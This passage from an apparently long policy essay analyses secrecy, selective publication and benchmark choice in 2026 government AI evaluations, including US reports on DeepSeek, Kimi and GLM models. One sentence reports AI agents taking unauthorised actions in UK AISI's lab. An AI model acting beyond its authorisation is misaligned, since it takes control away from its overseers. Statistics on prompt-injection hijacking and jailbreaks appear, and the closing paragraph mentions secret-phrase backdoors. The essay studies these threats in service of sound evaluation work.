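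OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on 4 August to review it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Some smaller companies also attended, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of these discussions. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies.

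Secrecy could also undermine the reviews. Companies can't easily prepare for a threshold they have never seen, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes a fair case for some secrecy, because detailed hacking benchmarks could show criminals how to assess and improve their own systems. That risk justifies hiding the tasks. Hiding the threshold might also be justified, since a developer could train a model to score just below it, though the developers most able to do so may learn the threshold anyway. It's much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how the government protects companies' secrets. Yet according to Fortune (2026), even the list of "trusted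 partners" that get early access to the models was unknown to the public and much of the industry.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since. The order remains in place, and in October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening it, warned against relying entirely on "institutional faith".

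Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check the results of the classified tests or whether the tests follow the US centre's published drafts. Other institutes that rely on those drafts may therefore be adopting a method that the US government doesn't use for its most important decisions.

### Testing by permission

The American reviews are formally voluntary, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. According to Forlini, in June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to improve the models' security. The UK institute has no such power and depends on developers' goodwill.

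Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic had said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Later that month, the White House's request to withhold new models from Britain became public. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The UK institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or American agencies had finished reviewing that model first.

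The British government did not criticise Anthropic, and a spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. That may have been ordinary diplomacy, but an institute that needs access to a developer's next model also has a reason to avoid criticising the developer.

The same reason could affect what an institute publishes. Suppose it finds a serious flaw and thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will stop cooperating if it says so publicly. If it expects to test eight more of that developer's models, it would lose an average of 0.8 future tests by publishing. A favourable report carries no such risk. Suppose the institute then tests ten models and finds serious flaws in three. If it publishes all seven favourable reports but only one of the unfavourable ones, even accurate reports would mislead readers, who would see serious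 flaws in one model out of eight (12.5%) instead of three out of ten (30%).

The UK institute's dependence on goodwill has clearly not silenced it. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and The Next Web calls the institute one of the most direct critics of how such agents behave. But outsiders can't observe whether it has softened other reports or decided not to write them.

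The institute has also taken on two roles that are in tension. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, describes independent evaluators as both a check on companies' safety claims and a "constructive partner" to them. A partner tells the developer about a weakness so that the developer can fix it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That probably made the models safer, but customers who never hear about the vulnerabilities can't judge how careful the developer was in the first place.

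Members of Parliament have had trouble finding out more. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. Slow scheduling may fully explain the delay, but a parliamentary committee should find it easier than most outsiders to get an answer.

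### Motives that outsiders can't see

An evaluator usually has a respectable reason for withholding something, and often a selfish one as well.

| What the evaluator withholds | A good reason | A self-interested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | Developers could train models on them | Critics could show that the tasks were too easy |
| A successful jailbreak | Criminals could use it | The developer would be embarrassed |
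| A score for dangerous biology | It could draw malicious users to the model | The model might face new restrictions |
| The threshold for a review | Developers could aim just below it | Officials could make exceptions for favoured companies |
| The list of models tested | The developer gave access in confidence | The list would show which developers had refused |

Outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator withheld a result because it was dangerous to publish or because it would damage the company that built the model. To find out whether a jailbreak was too dangerous to publish, they would have to see it. The evaluator may not be sure of its own motives either, since both reasons tend to be strongest at the same time. For example, a test showing that a model is very good at helping people make weapons is about the most dangerous result to publish, and also the most damaging to the company.

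Outsiders can check whether an institute withholds results consistently. If it publishes detailed transcripts when a domestic model does well on a test, but cites security to withhold them when one does badly on the same test, security is probably not the real reason. The Canadian paper's advice to disclose conflicts of interest also helps a little. By that standard, a report should state who gave the evaluator access, on what terms, and whether the developer could ask for changes before publication. Neither helps much if the institute publishes nothing.

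### Making secrecy easier to check

Tiered access, which the Canadian paper recommends, deals best with the good reasons for secrecy. An institute can give the public a summary and let a few vetted outsiders see the rest. Those outsiders could publicly confirm that a gap in the report was justified without revealing what was left out. RUSI (2026), the London defence institute, has worked with outside experts on a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access to companies' closed models. But each additional reader could leak the material. If each of ten Network members had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Sharing with only one ally would keep the chance at 2%, but a close ally is also less likely to complain about a suspicious gap.

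Report templates are easier to introduce, and the US centre has already published one. If a template has a space for the number of tests the evaluator ran, readers can see when it is blank, but they might never notice the same omission in a free-form report. ISED wants templates to stay flexible because rigid ones could encourage gaming and hold back new methods. That's reasonable for most of a report, but it also lets evaluators skip awkward questions. Requiring a few items, such as how many tests the evaluator ran and how many it left out, would do little harm.

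With advance registration, evaluators would list their tests before running them. Medicine provides good evidence for this practice. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared medical journals with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials because companies had to register them with the agency in advance. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were presented as positive, and only three were clearly reported as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

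An AI evaluator could register a test without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but if the evaluator later shows an inspector the file, the inspector can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. If the evaluator also had to announce when it had finished, outsiders would know that a result existed even if they never saw it. In the earlier example with free disclosure, that would lower customers' estimate of a silent developer from 53 to 40, so the developer with 50 would disclose.

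Registration would be messier for AI evaluations than for drug trials. Evaluators often have only a week or two with an unreleased model, and they change their tests after trial runs reveal problems. They would need a way to register those changes, which a dishonest evaluator could abuse, but a record of changes would still be more informative than no record.

Held-out test sets, which evaluators keep private so that models can't train on them, protect results from contamination and can also help detect it in public tasks. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 200 equally difficult tasks into two halves and publishes one. A later model solves 83% of the public half and 70% of the private half. The standard error of the 13-point gap is about 6 points, so the model has probably seen some of the public tasks. With only 20 private tasks, the standard error would be about 11 points and the gap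 could easily be chance. ISED concludes that evaluators need to keep a large share of the tasks private, partly because developers can use the public ones to generate similar training data. But the more tasks an evaluator keeps private, the more outsiders have to take on trust. A government that hosts the private tasks could also quietly show them to its own companies.

Legal duties change incentives most directly. An institute with a right to test models would not risk losing access by publishing a harsh report. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety documents. They can redact sensitive parts, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could check it later.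 Even the Trump administration has moved in this direction. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

A law tied to sales doesn't cover a model that nobody sells in the country. A British law requiring tests before a model went on sale there would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at its launch, when only American organisations could use it. Governments also have to enforce disclosure laws. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined about 4,200 trials whose sponsors had to report results within a year of finishing under American law. Only 41% of the trials had results reported on time, and regulators had not yet fined anyone for being late.

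Governments are harder to bind than companies, because no outside authority can make them publish results on their own companies' models. If one of the two governments in the table passed a law requiring itself to publish everything, it would get −3 and the other would have no reason to follow. It could instead promise to publish if, and only if, the other did. The other government would then get 2 by publishing and 0 by withholding, so it would publish. But the promise works only if each government can tell whether the other has published everything, which would require a register of tests that both trusted.

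## Government tests of other countries' models

Governments have reasons to hide flaws in their own companies' models, but not in a rival country's models. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the US centre published at least six evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no comparable report on an American model in that period.

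### The first DeepSeek report

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The centre announced the first on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

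| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in programming and hacking |
| Cost | One American model did similar work for 35% less |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, and the American models 8% |
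| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |

The security results matter most to a company building an agent, but the announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean rates of 48% and 4%, or 6% and 0.5%. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) misreported the cost result as DeepSeek costing 35% more. The rival model costs 35% less, which makes DeepSeek about 54% more expensive.

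Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick conflated price and popularity with safety, though they have little to do with it. He announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A congressman soon cited the evaluation to support banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

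### Which American models to compare

The angriest reply, Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "hit piece". Hartford builds open models without the usual refusals, and so has a stake in the matter. Hartford complained that the centre had compared DeepSeek with closed American models, used private benchmarks that nobody else could check, and tested only for Chinese political bias.

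The first complaint is partly wrong, because anyone can download gpt-oss, but that comparison supports Hartford's case. These are some of the scores, in percent, that CAISI published in December 2025.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
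| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the full list. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is true only in comparison with GPT-5. That comparison is relevant to a company that can use any model, but a hospital that has to keep its data on its own computers needs the comparison with gpt-oss.

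Some other complaints are weaker. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the centre had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, but that model had come out the same week. The centre also disclosed a flaw that favoured the American model GPT-5, which had found a Cybench answer online in three cases. NIST reported no such cases for the two DeepSeek models it checked. Cybench has 40 tasks, so those cases could account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33-point lead.

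### Safeguards on and safeguards off

The centre ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines instead of using the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Hartford argued that the centre had blurred the distinction between the two. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to China, but people who run the weights themselves do not.

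CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the leading American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the security and safeguard tests, it used the public versions, with the filters on. It tested the Chinese models without added filters throughout, since someone who downloads the weights gets none.

Each choice is defensible, because the capability tests measure what a model can do at its best and the safeguards tests measure what the public can get from it. But the American results describe two different configurations. No publicly available version of Opus 4.8 has both the hacking score in the capability table and the protection in the safeguards table.

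A company that hosts a Chinese model can add its own filter, as Hartford recommends. If a filter blocked nine in ten of the malicious requests that R1-0528 answered, the share answered would fall from 94% to about 9%, close to the 8% for American models. A criminal running a private copy would leave the filter out, so 94% is still the right figure for judging the risk of criminal use.

### Later American reports

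The centre does not appear to have answered Hartford, but its later reports deal with some of the complaints. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. It found that none of 31 publicly available attacks could hijack GLM-5.2.

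Political content is harder to test fairly. In the December 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The result therefore depends heavily on which language the testers choose. A model that follows China's rules for chatbots may also do badly on the American test. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on political content.

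The choice of benchmarks can matter just as much. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was two months old, while the centre put it eight months behind the leading models. Different selections from the centre's nine scores can support either conclusion.

| Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, average | Opus 4.6, average |
|---|---|---|
| Five in science and mathematics | 91% | 89% |
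| Four in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning | 49% | 62% |

The centre's statistical model gives five domains equal weight. Opus 4.6 scores 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so Opus should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. The gap would shrink if science and mathematics had more weight.

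The centre says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, a good defence against the charge of picking them to suit the conclusion. Outsiders would find this easier to believe if the centre published a dated list in advance. By July it had changed the set anyway. It added ExploitBench, the public set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, and left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek had trailed Opus by 17 points, though this omission did not make the next Chinese model look worse.

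The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 that month raises a different problem, because nobody could rerun its comparison exactly. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the test did not name the American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2%. It named only the Chinese developer, while the Network's later joint exercises named none. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged that Kimi K3's overall hacking estimate was less certain than the others because it came from that one benchmark.

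### The British study of open-weight models

In July 2026 UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared models that anyone can download with models that their developers control, and found that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both Chinese, but the study does not mention China.

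On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so the headline range understates how far behind DeepSeek is.

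The UK institute treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. Defenders have to fix their systems before a downloadable model matches today's best closed models, because its developer can't withdraw it or ban people who misuse it. A small gap gives them less time to do this. Lutnick, by contrast, presented a large gap as a victory for American companies. The UK study also lists benefits of open models, such as keeping data private. Britain had less commercial interest in the result because all the closed models in the comparison came from American companies, although the institute depends on those companies for access.

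The two institutes' results agree quite well despite the difference in tone. Both judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though they used different sets of tasks.

### Shared benchmarks in China

China is not a member of the Network, but its developers already use many of the same tests. Z.ai published results for GLM-5.3 on two public hacking benchmarks in August 2026. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

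No agreement required Z.ai to use tests that foreign customers know. Those customers learn little from a high score on a Chinese test they have never heard of, so a company that wants to sell abroad has a strong reason to use familiar ones. Z.ai even published a comparison that it lost, which makes this one of the better examples of convergence without enforcement. But the example covers only developers' tests of capability, not the Chinese government's rules for chatbots.

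Chinese institutions also test American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, runs OpenCompass, a platform that has compared models from both countries since 2023 using Western tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. In July 2025 the laboratory assessed American and Chinese models for severe risks and judged that none had reached its early-warning level for hacking. There appears to be no public Chinese government report that singles out an American company the way the DeepSeek evaluation singled out DeepSeek.

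Chinese testers would also find such a report harder to produce. The US centre could download DeepSeek's weights without permission, but a Chinese institute can reach most leading American models only through their developers' services, with the safeguards on. A rival government can therefore test a model with published weights much more thoroughly than a closed one.

### What a trusted test is worth to a rival

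Agreeing on tests raises the reward for misusing them. People have little reason to believe a government that invents a test and announces that its rival failed, but a score on a test the rival also uses is much more convincing. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of benefit if everyone believed its claim that its companies are far ahead. If 20% of its audience would believe a result from its own test and 80% would believe one from a common test, it would gain 2 units by using its own test and 8 by using the common one.

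A government can make its own country's model look better without falsifying any scores, by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but their scores on each of ten common benchmarks differ by chance and specialisation, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the government publishes only the three benchmarks that most favour its country's model, that model will appear to lead by about 5 points on average. Anyone who reruns those three tests will get the same scores, so *c* is close to zero, as with hidden results.

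Such a lead has many uses. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition. The article opened with GLM-5.3's narrow win over Mythos 5, so developers can also gain from selective comparisons.

### Letting the other side answer

Open tests are useful because the criticised party can run the seven that were left out. Suppose a government gains 3 from a full, fair comparison and 8 from a selective one that goes unexposed, but loses 8 if a rival exposes it. If the probability of exposure is *q*, the expected value of the selective comparison is 8(1 − *q*) − 8*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* is above about 31%. Public tasks and settings raise *q* because the rival can check the result without anyone's permission.

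Unsuitable test settings nearly led Japan's AI Safety Institute to greatly underestimate a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. In the institute's first ExploitBench run, the model averaged 0.61 out of 16, less than the older GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese press report. The institute read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted any code for scoring. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test program handled the model's reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. This was above Opus 4.8's 5.22, though the institute apparently did not rerun Opus with the new settings.

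A government that wanted to belittle Chinese AI could have published the 0.61 figure and pointed to a respected public benchmark. Others would soon have challenged it, because Z.ai had published a score equal to about 8.7. The US centre reported about 9.8, counting the best of three attempts. Its figure was higher than the developer's own, which suggests that the centre reported honestly. This is weaker evidence than it would be on a mathematics test, because a high hacking score also supports a warning about Chinese models.

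Rushed testing would make such mistakes more likely. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a proposal for the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. A tester with three days might well publish the first score without finding out why it was so low. The translation's introduction dismisses the report as a product of confrontational thinking.

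Developers can't answer results from private tests in this way. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the centre's private programming test, but can't rerun it. The centre has a good reason to keep the tasks private, and DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on the centre's public hacking test. An outside body could hold the private tasks and run them for both sides, much as the ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

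Shared benchmarks cannot settle some accusations. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that the risks were growing as Chinese models became more capable, and that their behaviour could differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Lutnick had instead found danger in DeepSeek's weakness. The committee may be right about hidden behaviour, since a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase would not affect any of these scores. But a Chinese developer has no way to rebut the claim, because good results on ordinary evaluations would not count as evidence against it.
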